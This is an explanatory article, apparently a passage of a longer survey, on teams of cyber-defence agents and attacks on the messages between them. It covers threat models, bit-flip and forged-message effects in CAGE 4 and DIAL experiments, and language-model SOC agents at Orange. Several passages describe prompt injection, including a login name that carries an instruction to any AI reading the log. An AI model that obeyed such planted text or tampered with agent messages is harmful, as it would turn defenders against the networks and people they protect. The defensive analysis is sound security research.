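# Multi-agent systems for cyber security and attacks on the messages between their agents

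## What defensive agent teams are and what can happen to their messages

A multi-agent system for cyber defence is a group of programs that guard a computer network and coordinate by exchanging messages. Each program, called an agent, observes part of the network, decides what to do and acts towards a goal with some independence from the people who run it. One agent might read a mail server's logs while another controls a firewall and a third picks out the alerts that need a closer look. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system more generally as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. A channel is whatever carries a message between agents, such as a network link, a message queue or a memory that one agent writes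 to and another reads.

The idea of defensive agent teams predates today's language models. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, drew up an architecture for NATO in which agents spread across a military system combine their local observations and divide a response plan into local actions. Both steps depend on messages between the agents. Their definition of an agent also requires it to be trustworthy, meaning that it will not deceive other agents or human operators. An attacker with access to the messages can cause the same deception even when every agent works as designed.

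### Why use several agents

No single point in a network gives a view of the whole. A program on a laptop can watch that laptop's processes, and a program at the border between two subnets (segments of a network) can watch the traffic that crosses, but neither can watch both. All the data could be sent to one central agent, but collecting it can overwhelm the network. For this reason, network operation centres often strictly limit how much data even human defenders may request, according to Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025). *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, their paper, instead gives each agent one subnet to watch and lets the agents send each other very short messages. Central monitoring is impossible for some of the military systems that Theron and colleagues had in mind. A vehicle with a poor connection has to rely on the software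 on board for its defence, with no specialist there to help.

Agents can also divide the work by task. In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026) simulated a network in which two agents monitor and repair the machines in their own subnets, while a third can only block traffic. A security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor an organisation for attacks and respond to them, divides its work similarly. Sorting alerts and investigating them are separate jobs, and containment (cutting off a suspect machine, account or connection) often needs separate authority. Some SOCs already give parts of this work to AI agents.

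Security companies also report that intruders are getting faster. They track "breakout time", the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to another one on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average in CrowdStrike's 2018 report as 1 hour and 58 minutes, and quotes a CrowdStrike executive's estimate that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. CrowdStrike sells faster defence, so it has an interest in these numbers. Microsoft, which also sells security products, similarly found that AI has cut the steps after a break-in, such as finding credentials and moving between machines, from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

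An attack in September 2026 on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit, shows where defenders lose time. DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, lists the case as an attack involving AI agents. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, reports that the intruders exploited two previously unknown flaws in the institute's helpdesk software and had full control of the server within seconds. Columbus reports that, by the institute's own timings, it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine to contain it. Detection was quick enough to beat CrowdStrike's average intruder, but response and containment, which took another 28 hours, were too slow. DIVD is an unusual case because its volunteers had to assemble in person. It credits its staff and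 its segmented network with keeping the attackers from going deeper.

Speed is a reason to automate, but not by itself a reason to use a team of agents. If one agent in a team has only seconds to act on another's warning, no person reads the warning first.

### How a message enters a decision

Defensive agents come in two main kinds, and a message works differently in each.

A trained agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. It learned the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards, usually in a simulated network. In the system that Contractor and colleagues built, the agent sees each machine in its subnet as four binary digits, two for recent hostile activity and two for the machine's apparent condition. At every step, a neural network takes in these digits, the agent's identity, its previous action, and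 the message that a teammate sent one step earlier. The neural network converts each input into a list of 128 numbers and adds the lists together. It then uses the sum and a memory of earlier steps to score every available action and every message the agent could send next.

So the teammate's message and the agent's own observations end up in the same list of numbers. The message is a real number during training and a single bit in operation, although other simulated defenders send eight bits. Even one bit can matter a good deal. Contractor and colleagues keep the "analyse" action, a costly inspection of a machine, locked until the agent either detects a threat itself or receives any message. In the simulations by Popa and colleagues, the firewall agent sees only which subnets have a block in place, so it relied on a subnet agent's alert to decide when to block. Some agents that could each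 see only one machine started inspections and repairs based solely on their peers' reports.

A language-model agent is built around a large language model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines such agents by their ability to take in information from their surroundings, plan in several steps, call external tools or run code, and update their memory after acting. A message reaches this kind of agent as text in its context window, which is the text the model reads before it writes anything. The same window holds the operator's instructions, log extracts and the results of earlier tool calls. Labels can mark which part is which, but the model reads all of it as one sequence and has to infer which parts are instructions.

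### Notation

We can represent a team of agents as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$, where the nodes are agents and an edge $(i, j)$ means that agent $i$ can send messages to agent $j$. Edges have a direction, so $j$ may have no way to reply. If agents share a memory, each agent that writes to it has an edge to every agent that reads it.

Write $m_{ij}^t$ for the message that $i$ sends to $j$ in round $t$, and $\varnothing$ for no message. What $j$ actually receives is $\hat m_{ij}^t$. Leaving out memory of earlier rounds, agent $j$ then chooses its next action $u_j$ from its own observation $o_j$ and from whatever came in:

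$$u_j^{t+1} = \pi_j\left(o_j^{t+1}, \{\hat m_{ij}^t : (i,j) \in E\}\right)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the agent's policy, which is the learned network in a trained agent, or the language model and its standing instructions in a language-model agent. The policy works only from $\hat m$ and has no direct access to $m$. Anything an attacker does to a message affects either how $\hat m$ relates to $m$ or who chooses $m$.

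Popa and colleagues use a graph of this kind, and their training method learns which edges to include. A setting $S$ between 0 and 1 fixes the number of active channels at $S \times N^2$ for $N$ agents, so ten agents with $S = 0.2$ would use 20 of 100 possible entries. Having fewer channels gives an attacker fewer places to interfere, but it also leaves each agent with fewer other agents to check a report against.

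### Four properties of a message

Security engineers ask four things of a message, and each can fail while the others hold.

Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read a message. If it fails, an intruder could learn that the team will isolate a database server in two minutes and use that time to copy the data.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the message without authority. The *data integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies this to data in storage, during processing and in transit. Integrity fails if someone changes the server's name in a containment request, which could lead the team to cut off the wrong machine.

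Authenticity is the property that a message came from its purported source. It fails if an intruder sends an "all clear" in the name of the agent that monitors the server. US law treats authenticity as part of integrity (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *§3542. Definitions*, 2011), but it is useful to separate them here. NIST's *authenticity* entry also has a broader definition that includes "confidence in the validity" of a message. The narrower definition is safer for agent teams because a message can come from the agent it names and still be false.

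Dover, in *FISMA*, quotes the statutory definition of availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Availability fails if an alert waits in a flooded queue until ransomware has finished encrypting the files.

### Five powers of an attacker

A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. The classic one for the internet comes from Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards. They assume that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel and can read any message, as well as remove, change or inject messages without detection. They also assume that the machines at either end have not been compromised, because protection is "extraordinarily difficult" once one of them has been. Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to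 evolving Internet thread model*, proposed widening the model, on the grounds that protocols often need protection against compromised or malicious endpoints too. In a team of agents, such an endpoint would be an agent under the attacker's control.

This gives five powers. Suppose agent A monitors server 7 and agent B runs the firewall. Agent A finds signs of an intruder and sends agent B a warning to cut off server 7.

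| Power | In symbols | What happens to the warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The attacker learns $m_{AB}^t$ | The intruder finds out that A has noticed, and moves to another machine | Encryption |
| Altering | $\hat m_{AB}^t \neq m_{AB}^t$, neither empty | "Server 7" becomes "server 9", and B cuts off a healthy machine | An integrity check that depends on a secret key |
| Injecting | $m_{AB}^t = \varnothing$ but $\hat m_{AB}^t \neq \varnothing$ | B acts on a warning that A never sent | Proof of who sent the message, and when |
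| Blocking or delaying | $\hat m_{AB}^t = \varnothing$, or the message arrives in a later round | B does nothing, or acts too late | Acknowledgements, a second route, a rule for what to do when A goes silent |
| Controlling agent A | $\hat m_{AB}^t = m_{AB}^t$, but the attacker chose it | A reports that server 7 is clean | Evidence that does not come from A, and limits on what B does on A's word alone |

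The remedies for altered messages and injected messages overlap. As Rescorla and Korver note, knowing that a message is unchanged is not much use unless the receiver also knows who sent it, and a digital signature can establish both. A signature alone cannot stop a replay, in which the attacker records a genuine warning on Monday and sends it again on Thursday. The signature is still valid, so B also needs a time stamp or a serial number.

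Cryptography cannot make a blocked message arrive. B can at best notice that a message is missing, and some designs make even this hard. In the one-bit scheme of Contractor and colleagues, an agent whose message is 0 need not send anything, so the receiver cannot tell a blocked alert from a quiet subnet. Blocking a 1 therefore has the same effect as altering it to a 0.

Encryption and signatures do not protect agent B from a compromised agent A. A still holds its keys, so its false messages pass every check on the channel.

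Attackers do not always have all five powers. Rescorla and Korver describe attacks that need only the ability to read traffic, such as stealing passwords sent over the network, and one by an attacker who could write to the network but not read from it. Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack that rewrites text messages between language-model agents, assumes control of the channel, so its experimental results do not carry over to an attacker who can only block messages or who already controls an agent.

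### When a correctly delivered message does harm

Most programs that receive network data require a fixed format. A firewall that expects an address and a port number will reject a paragraph of English, and the worst a well-formed message can do is give the wrong address. Schroeder de Witt notes that modern language-model agents often communicate in free-form text rather than through rigid interfaces, and regards this freedom as essential to their ability to handle varied tasks. This freedom also means that any message may contain something the receiver treats as an instruction.

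Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. Suppose agent A summarises failed logins for agent B. An outsider tries to log in with a "user name" that is really an instruction to any AI system that reads the log. A sensibly includes the strange user name in its report. B may then obey the instruction, even though the report really came from A, arrived on time, and nobody else read or changed it.

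The outsider in this example needed only to type into a login form, and had none of the five powers. If A itself had followed the sentence, the outsider would have gained something close to the fifth power, control of an agent, without breaking into any machine. Hossain and colleagues warn that prompt injection can change an agent's goals, and through them its plans and choice of tools, and that the effects may go unnoticed until many steps later.

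CrowdStrike reports that attackers have already injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. These cases involve input from outsiders, so they do not show how far a planted instruction travels once agents pass it to each other.

The damage a malicious message could do depends on the agent that receives it. A defender can test how a trained agent responds to both possible values of a one-bit message. There are too many possible text messages to test them all, so the harm is limited only by what the receiving agent's tools and permissions allow it to do.

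## Trained agents that defend simulated networks, and what they tell each other

NATO's research group on autonomous cyber defence published a design for a defensive agent in March 2018 and revised it in September 2019. The revision, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), gives the agent five main functions: recognising the state of the network, planning a response, carrying it out, collaborating with other agents, and learning. The design is intended for a vehicle, ship or drone on a battlefield, where the enemy may jam the radio or listen in. The agent should therefore be able to collaborate, but also to work without any messages.

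The revised version contains a scenario in which messages fail. Three agents (Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23) each guard one device, such as an Android phone, and a command node coordinates them. Malware called Red-35 gets onto Blue-17's device.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 infiltrates the device, and Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
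| 3 | With no answer from the command node, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both peers receive the request |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks Red-35's communication or diverts it into a decoy system |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives, and Blue-17 finds its signature invalid |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself onto Blue-23's device |

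The times only illustrate the order of events and do not predict the speed of any real system. In this example, Blue-17 spends almost ten of the first twelve seconds waiting for replies because it seeks confirmation before doing anything destructive. An enemy who can only jam the radio therefore slows the agent down and leaves it to act on less evidence.

The agents encrypt their messages and hide them in ordinary traffic. They also send messages to the command node in small pieces over different routes, and the node keeps changing its address. Replies carry a signature and a time stamp, which Blue-17 uses to reject the reply from Blue-23.

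Blue-17 then infers that Blue-23 may be compromised, and acts as if this were certain. The inference is weak because an attacker who controlled Blue-23 would probably also hold its signing key, and could send a false reply with a valid signature. An invalid signature is better evidence that someone altered the reply in transit or forged it without the key, and in either case Blue-23 might not be compromised. An attacker able to corrupt a single reply could therefore get one defender to wipe out another. The scenario also seems to conflict with an earlier rule in the same document, which allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides.

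### The CAGE 4 challenge

Nobody ran the Blue-17 scenario as an experiment. Researchers mostly use simulators to measure how well a team of agents defends a network, particularly the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, bases a series of public competitions on CybORG. *CAGE Challenge 4*, which opened in February 2024, was the first in the series with a team of defenders guarding an enterprise network. Its organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, describe it in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) as a test of whether multi-agent learning can overcome the difficulty single agents have with large networks.

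The simulated network belongs to a military base that coordinates drone patrols. It has a headquarters with three security zones, two deployed networks with two zones each, and a contractor network. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the numbers change between episodes. Four defenders guard one zone each in the deployed networks, and a fifth guards all three headquarters zones. The contractor network has no defender, and the attacker starts there and always keeps a foothold.

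Simulated users work on every machine. They sometimes open phishing emails, which can let the attacker into a new zone, and about 1% of their actions set off a false alert.

At each step a defender sees the phase of the mission, which connections its firewall blocks and which it should block, and two yes-or-no values for each machine: whether the monitoring has flagged a malicious process, and whether it has flagged a malicious connection. It also receives an eight-bit message from each of its four teammates. With nine subnets (counting the internet) and room for 16 machines in each zone, a defender with one zone receives

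$$1 + (3 \times 9 + 2 \times 16) + 4 \times 8 = 92$$

numbers per step. Of these, 32 come from teammates, or just over a third. The headquarters defender receives 210 numbers, again with 32 from teammates.

Monitoring is automatic. A defender can also analyse a machine (two steps), set up a decoy service (two), remove malicious processes (three), restore a machine to a known good state (five), or block or allow traffic between zones (one). The defender cannot cancel an action once it has started, and users cannot work on a machine during a restore.

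The team starts with zero points and can only lose them. It loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The size of the loss depends on the mission. For example, when a user cannot work in the operational zone of the first deployed network, the team loses one point in the opening phase but ten once that network's mission is active. A team's score is its average over 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

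TTCP let CAGE 4 participants decide what the eight-bit messages contain. The messages get through regardless of what the firewalls block, and undefined messages consist of zeros. None of the attacker's permitted actions reads, changes or stops a message, so a CAGE 4 score measures defence over a channel that always works.

### Two ways to use eight bits

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put trained agents and language-model agents in one team, so they needed a message format that both kinds could use. They numbered the defenders from 0 to 4 and gave each bit a fixed meaning.

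| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Bit $j$ is 1 if the sender has detected malicious activity from defender $j$'s network |
| 5 and 6 | The state of the sender's own network: 00 for no compromise, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for an intruder with user access, 11 for an intruder with administrator access |
| 7 | 1 if the sender is still busy with an action |

In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues (2026) used four of the same eight bits to give the number of infected processes in the sender's zone and the other four to give the number of suspicious events. They also tried a two-bit message that signals malicious activity and an eight-bit message that identifies the action the sender intends to take.

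The following example is an illustration and does not come from an experiment. Suppose defender 2 finds an intruder with user access on one of its machines. It has also seen hostile connections from defender 3's zone, and it is busy removing a malicious process. In the format of Castro and colleagues it broadcasts

$$00010\;\;10\;\;1$$

If an attacker flips bit 5, the other defenders receive

$$00010\;\;00\;\;1$$

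and would conclude that defender 2's zone is clean. The rest of the message is still true. Defender 3's zone still appears as a source of attacks and defender 2 still appears busy, so nothing looks out of place. The same flip in a message from a quiet zone, which is all zeros, would invent an intruder.

Every combination of eight bits has a meaning in this format, so a receiver cannot recognise a flipped bit from the message alone. The all-zero message means "no compromise, no attacks seen, ready to act", but the simulator also supplies it when a defender sends nothing. If a real system did the same, blocking a warning would turn it into an all-clear, as in the one-bit scheme.

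When a message contains a count, the damage depends on which bit the attacker flips. In ordinary binary, a count of one infected process is written as 0001. Flipping the last bit changes the count to zero, and flipping the first changes it to nine.

An attacker could also benefit from reading the messages without changing them. Bit 7 would show when a defender is busy, and a defender that has just begun to restore a machine can do nothing else for five steps.

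Castro and colleagues found that agents act on these reports. In one set-up, a language-model agent guarded the headquarters and four trained agents guarded the other zones. When a teammate reported a possible compromise, the language-model agent sometimes removed processes or blocked traffic in response. A false report could have triggered the same actions, which lose points if they stop users from working. The agent also misread some messages even with no attacker involved. For example, it mistook a message from defender 3 for one from defender 4, which has the same effect as a forged sender.

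The trained agents in this study ran a version of KEEP, a model from the company Cybermonic that represents the network as a graph of machines, files and connections. Against several types of attacker, a team of only these agents scored −493 on average. A team that used the small language model GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547 and took about 100 times as long to run. Each test covered only two episodes, and the language model is old and weak by current standards, so the gap is a poor guide to what today's models could do. The experiment also included no team with messages switched off, so the effect of the messages on either score is unknown.

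### Messages that agents invent themselves

People designed both of these formats, but in the one-bit system of Contractor and colleagues, messages have no meaning when training begins, and the agents have to develop one using Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL). Foerster and colleagues introduced this method in 2016 and tried it on simple cooperative puzzles.

Learning to communicate is difficult because a message earns no reward itself. Any benefit from agent A's message comes later, when agent B does something useful with it. With plain trial and error, A would have to find a helpful message by chance at the same time as B found a helpful response.

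DIAL gives A more direct feedback. During training the message $m_{AB}^t$ is a real number, so the training program can calculate how a slightly higher or lower value would have changed B's error. It then works backwards to the weights $\theta$ with which A computed the message:

$$\frac{\partial L_B^{t+1}}{\partial m_{AB}^t} \cdot \frac{\partial m_{AB}^t}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $L_B^{t+1}$ is the error in B's estimate of the reward from its next action. The left-hand factor passes from B back to A through the channel, and the right-hand factor stays inside A. The training program adds their product to A's usual corrections, so A learns to send values that help B decide.

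The agents round their messages to single bits only in operation, because rounding during training would cut off the feedback. A tiny change in $m$ nearly always leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the left-hand factor would be zero and A would learn nothing from the feedback.

Contractor and colleagues tested the method in CybORG on a network with two subnets, one for users and one for critical operations, and later on a network with three. One agent defended each subnet. An episode lasted 30 steps, or 60 on the larger network, and training ran for 640,000 episodes. As in CAGE 4, the agents could only lose points. They lost 0.1 points per step while an intruder fully controlled an ordinary user's machine and 10 per step while one fully controlled the operational server. They also lost 0.5 for an unnecessary inspection and 1 for a block.

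They compared DIAL with the same method without messages, and with QMix, which uses information about the whole network in training but whose agents then act separately and send no messages. Contractor and colleagues give fuller results, including the runs without messages, in the 2024 thesis behind the paper. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations.

| Conditions | DIAL | DIAL without messages | QMix |
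|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of exploits detected | −4.9 ± 1.4 | −5.3 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.1 |
| 50% detected | −8.2 ± 1.5 | −9.1 ± 1.7 | −7.3 ± 1.2 |
| 50% detected, restricted actions | −6.4 ± 0.9 | −9.5 ± 1.5 | −7.1 ± 1.3 |
| The same, with blocking | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −16.9 ± 1.9 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| The same, with an ordinary user | −18.4 ± 1.8 | not run | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
| Blocking, three subnets | −26.4 ± 1.5 | not run | −43.4 ± 4.6 |
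| Blocking, 50% of port scans detected | −68.7 ± 22.4 | not run | −9.6 ± 1.5 |

In the first two tests, messages improved the score by less than one point, which is within the spread of the results. The agents warned each other early in training but gradually stopped. Because the attacker followed a script, the agents could learn roughly when it would strike from their memory of earlier steps. They could then restore the vulnerable machine every few steps without a warning from a teammate.

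Contractor and colleagues therefore changed the game. An agent could now remove or restore only after it had detected a threat. For the DIAL agents, "analyse" was also locked, but a teammate's message could unlock it. This time the agents developed a consistent signal. The agent in the operational subnet sent a 1 when it saw a port scan (an attempt to find out which services a machine offers). The agent in the user subnet then analysed its machines, found the hidden intruder and restored the infected machine. When blocking was available, the sender also cut off the user subnet in the meantime.

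The test with blocking shows the largest measured benefit, 13.3 points, but this figure overstates how much the messages help. Without messages, the team scored −9.5 when it could not block and −16.9 when it could. It could have matched its earlier score by never blocking, so much of the gap comes from learning to block badly in training. QMix is a fairer comparison because its agents also act without messages, and the advantage over it is 4.2 points.

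The last row of the table shows a risk of depending on messages. In all the other tests the agents detected every port scan, so a 1 had a reliable cause. When they detected only half of the scans, DIAL's cooperation broke down and its score fell to −68.7, while QMix was barely affected. This may be partly because Contractor and colleagues let the agents send messages at every step in this test, and because QMix could analyse machines at any time. No attacker tampered with the messages, so the result concerns unreliable evidence, and researchers have to test tampering separately.

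Newer methods learn faster, but it is less clear that they defend better. Popa and colleagues compared DIAL with CommFormer, a method that also learns which agents should be connected. CommFormer reached a good policy almost four times as fast. Its average score during training was −6.5 (standard deviation 5), against −7.9 (standard deviation 14) for DIAL. Both teams exchanged messages, so the comparison does not show how a team without communication would have done.

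### How much messages help

Evidence from CAGE 4 suggests that its defenders have little need for messages. KEEP was the best learned entry in the competition and came fifth overall, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). Castro and colleagues note that the submitted version did not use the eight-bit messages.

Hand-written rules beat the learned entries. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) attributes the rules' success to practices such as ordering only valid actions, filtering alerts, following the traffic policy for each phase, and choosing carefully when to remove and when to restore. A defender can do all of these from its own observations.

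Rigoni and colleagues trained teams with each of their three message types and without messages, and averaged the results over five runs. The messages brought no significant benefit, and teams using the two-bit version did worse than teams without messages. The eight-bit versions helped early in training, but the advantage disappeared later.

The messages may have contained little that a defender could use, or the training may have settled on a mediocre strategy in which extra information made no difference. Rigoni and colleagues consider both explanations possible. Their teams also scored below the best CAGE 4 entries, so a better-trained team might benefit more from its messages.

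A single evaluation on the benchmark could also easily miss a message format that improves the score by five or ten points. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran KEEP and got −191.3, close to its published −193.7. But they found that the scores of two copies of the same trained defender can differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 simulated networks, because the defender picks its actions partly at random.

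Some of what the score does measure has little to do with security. The simulator silently discards an order to a defender that is still busy, yet it deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, including the discarded ones. KEEP's software checks whether a defender is busy before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues turned this check off, the score fell by 99.6 points, almost entirely because of deductions for restores that never happened. A defender's official observation does not include whether it is busy, but bit 7 in the format of Castro and colleagues gives its teammates this information.

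Messages might be more valuable against a harsher attacker. When Rice and colleagues had the attacker concentrate on disrupting machines it already controlled, KEEP's score dropped to about −1,116. Rigoni and colleagues ran their message comparison in the baseline environment, so it does not cover this kind of attacker.

Whether a team should listen to its messages depends on what it gains from good ones and what it loses from bad ones. Suppose that honest messages improve the score by $g$ points per episode compared with a team that uses none, that corrupted messages worsen it by $\ell$ points, and that an attacker corrupts the messages in a share $p$ of episodes. Using them pays only if

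$$(1-p)\,g > p\,\ell, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

As a rough illustration from Contractor and colleagues' results, let $g = 4.2$, DIAL's advantage over QMix with blocking, and $\ell = 59.1$, its disadvantage when port scans became unreliable. Messages would then be worth using only if they went wrong in fewer than about 7% of episodes. The exact threshold means little because $\ell$ stands in for an attack that nobody carried out, but when messages help only a little, even a small risk of bad ones can outweigh the benefit.

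In CAGE 4, $g$ seems to be close to zero, and so is the threshold. Such a team loses little by distrusting its messages, and the easiest protection is to train the defenders without them. Attaching an authentication tag many times longer than the eight bits it protects would make little sense, as would collecting votes from all five defenders. Ignoring the messages is harder for a team that has already learned to depend on them, as the DIAL agents had.

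### From the simulator to real networks

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production trained by reinforcement learning to respond to intrusions. Companies instead automate their responses with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known sign of attack appears. The evidence for learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can train an agent on live intrusions in a working company.

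The trained defenders also have weaknesses. Rigoni and colleagues found that theirs often kept analysing a machine after the attacker had gained full control of it, when they should have taken stronger action. They concluded that such strategies are not ready for real use. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which trained defenders performed worse on networks and against attackers they had not met in training. KEEP handles part of this problem with a graph that can grow or shrink with the network, which let its developers adapt it to CAGE 4 with few changes.

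An organisation would probably have to retrain a defender for its own network, and the results of training are hard to predict. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its published training program, changing only the random starting point. The three defenders scored between −317 and −190 in the same simulator.

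## Language-model agents in security operations

The AI agents that companies do use in SOCs run on language models. They need no training in a simulated copy of the network, because the model can already read an alert, a log or a written procedure. Engineers give each agent instructions, tools and a job that a person used to do.

In a SOC, first-line analysts sort alerts, other staff investigate and contain attacks, and detection engineers write the rules that raise the alerts. Someone also has to look up what a suspicious machine does and who uses it.

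In July 2026, Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the French telecom company Orange, wrote one of the most detailed public accounts of agents doing this work, InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*. It describes five agents that protect a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network, which connects phones and routes their data.

| Agent | Job | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
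| Triage | Classifies an event and judges whether the pattern is new | Tasks for the detection-engineering and response agents |
| Context | Looks up the affected equipment, its place in the network and recent incidents | Background data for the other agents |
| Detection engineering | Writes a rule that would catch the pattern next time | A proposed rule with test cases |
| Response | Works out how to contain the threat | A proposed action, with an estimate of how much customer traffic it could affect |
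| Reviewer | Checks proposals against safety rules written as program code | Approval, rejection or referral to a human analyst |

Berroubache argues against giving the whole job to one large model because the data from a real SOC does not fit in one context window, the output varies from run to run, and a single edit to the instructions changes the behaviour of the entire SOC. The point about varying output is weak, because each agent in a team has the same problem and a reviewer with fixed rules could check a single agent just as well. Separate instructions and permissions are a better reason to use several agents. In this system, the response agent has read-only access to the network's controls while it prepares a proposal, so a mistake at that stage does not block anyone's access.

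### One alert in a mobile network

Two open protocols carry the agents' traffic. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, passes tasks and results between agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed, connects agents to tools and data. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now oversees both.

Berroubache's InfoQ article follows an unfamiliar signal from a User Plane Function (UPF), the part of the 5G core that carries customers' data.

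1. A conventional machine-learning model scores the sample for how unusual it is. Only samples above a threshold go on to the agents.
2. The triage agent asks the context agent, over MCP, what this UPF does, which customers depend on it and what has happened to it recently. It concludes that the pattern is new.
3. The triage agent sends out two tasks at the same time over A2A. It asks the detection-engineering agent for a rule that would have caught the pattern earlier, and the response agent for a way to contain the threat, on the assumption that the pattern is malicious.
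4. Both agents send their proposals to the reviewer, again over A2A.
5. If both proposals pass, the system deploys the rule and carries out the response. If either fails, a human analyst receives the case with the agents' reasoning attached.

The agents take a few seconds to process a case, including the review. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded needed 27 seconds to reach a second machine, so an automatic response could arrive in time if the filter spotted the intrusion early enough. A case sent to an analyst would almost certainly take longer.

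The filter in the first step is an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits past traffic data at random points until each sample stands alone. Unusual samples take fewer splits to isolate, so the model can recognise them without labelled examples of attacks. It scores a sample on 17 features in microseconds, according to a June 2026 post by Berroubache for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software for running large systems. Engineers retrain the model every week. Without the filter, every routine event would trigger several calls to a language model, and the cost would be prohibitive.

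The price of this arrangement is that an attack has to get past only one stage to escape the whole team. Suppose the filter forwards 95% of attacks, the triage agent recognises 95% of those, and the response and review stages deal correctly with 95% of the rest. The system then handles

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$$

or 86% of attacks. These percentages are invented, but the multiplication applies to any team that works in sequence. An attacker who can suppress the triage agent's message to the response agent has no need to fool anyone else.

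The system also keeps only summary statistics about the samples the filter rejects. Its operators can raise the threshold when the language models are overloaded. An attacker might therefore be able to hide a fairly quiet intrusion by producing many harmless anomalies at the same time.

A false alarm can also pass from agent to agent without being caught. In the example, the response agent does not check whether the pattern is malicious, because it is instructed to assume so. The reviewer considers how much damage the proposed action could do and how confident the response agent is in it, but neither check establishes whether the triage agent was right about the threat.

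### Results and rollout of the telecom system

Berroubache's InfoQ article reports that the average times to detect and respond to an incident each fell by about 40%. The agents produced more than 80 detection rules that nobody would otherwise have written. Each new rule takes a person about 15 minutes instead of three hours. The system monitors 15 to 20 network functions at once (10 to 20 in another passage).

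These results come from an internal benchmark and the operator's own incident records, with the operator's previous system as the baseline. Berroubache acknowledges this and warns that other organisations will start from a different baseline. The article does not give the original detection and response times, so a 40% cut could mean minutes or days. The operator introduced the filter, the agents and the automatic rule-writing together in one new design, so the figures do not separate the effect of having several agents from that of the other changes.

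The number of rules is weak evidence of their quality. The reviewer agent checked them all and people checked a sample, but the article doesn't report how many attacks the rules caught or how many false alarms they raised. Writing 80 rules by hand would have taken about 240 hours at three hours each, compared with about 20 hours at 15 minutes each. The time saved helps explain why a SOC would want the rules even if some turn out to be useless.

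It is also unclear how widely the system was used. The CNCF post from June describes a platform at Orange in active development, "with a rollout underway", and gives faster detection and response as a goal. The InfoQ article, published a month later, describes a production system that had improved over the past year and handled hundreds of cases a day. The article does not name the operator, but both accounts describe the same combination of protocols, filter and reviewer design, so they are very probably about the same system.

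Both could be true if the system runs on part of the network while the rollout continues. The InfoQ article mentions cost and delay problems that appeared only under production load, which suggests that the agents handled real traffic, but this doesn't show that they protect all of Orange's network.

The two accounts also organise the agents differently. In the CNCF version, a coordinator directs four agents that detect, analyse, remediate and notify, whereas in the InfoQ version the triage agent hands out tasks. In both, each task keeps the same identifier as it passes from agent to agent. Berroubache's team used one to reconstruct an automated decision in about 15 minutes and estimates that this would otherwise have taken a day.

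### Microsoft Perception

Orange built its system for its own use, while Microsoft sells one to customers. Microsoft announced Project Perception in July 2026, opened a public preview on 3 August and made the product generally available in November under the name Microsoft Perception.

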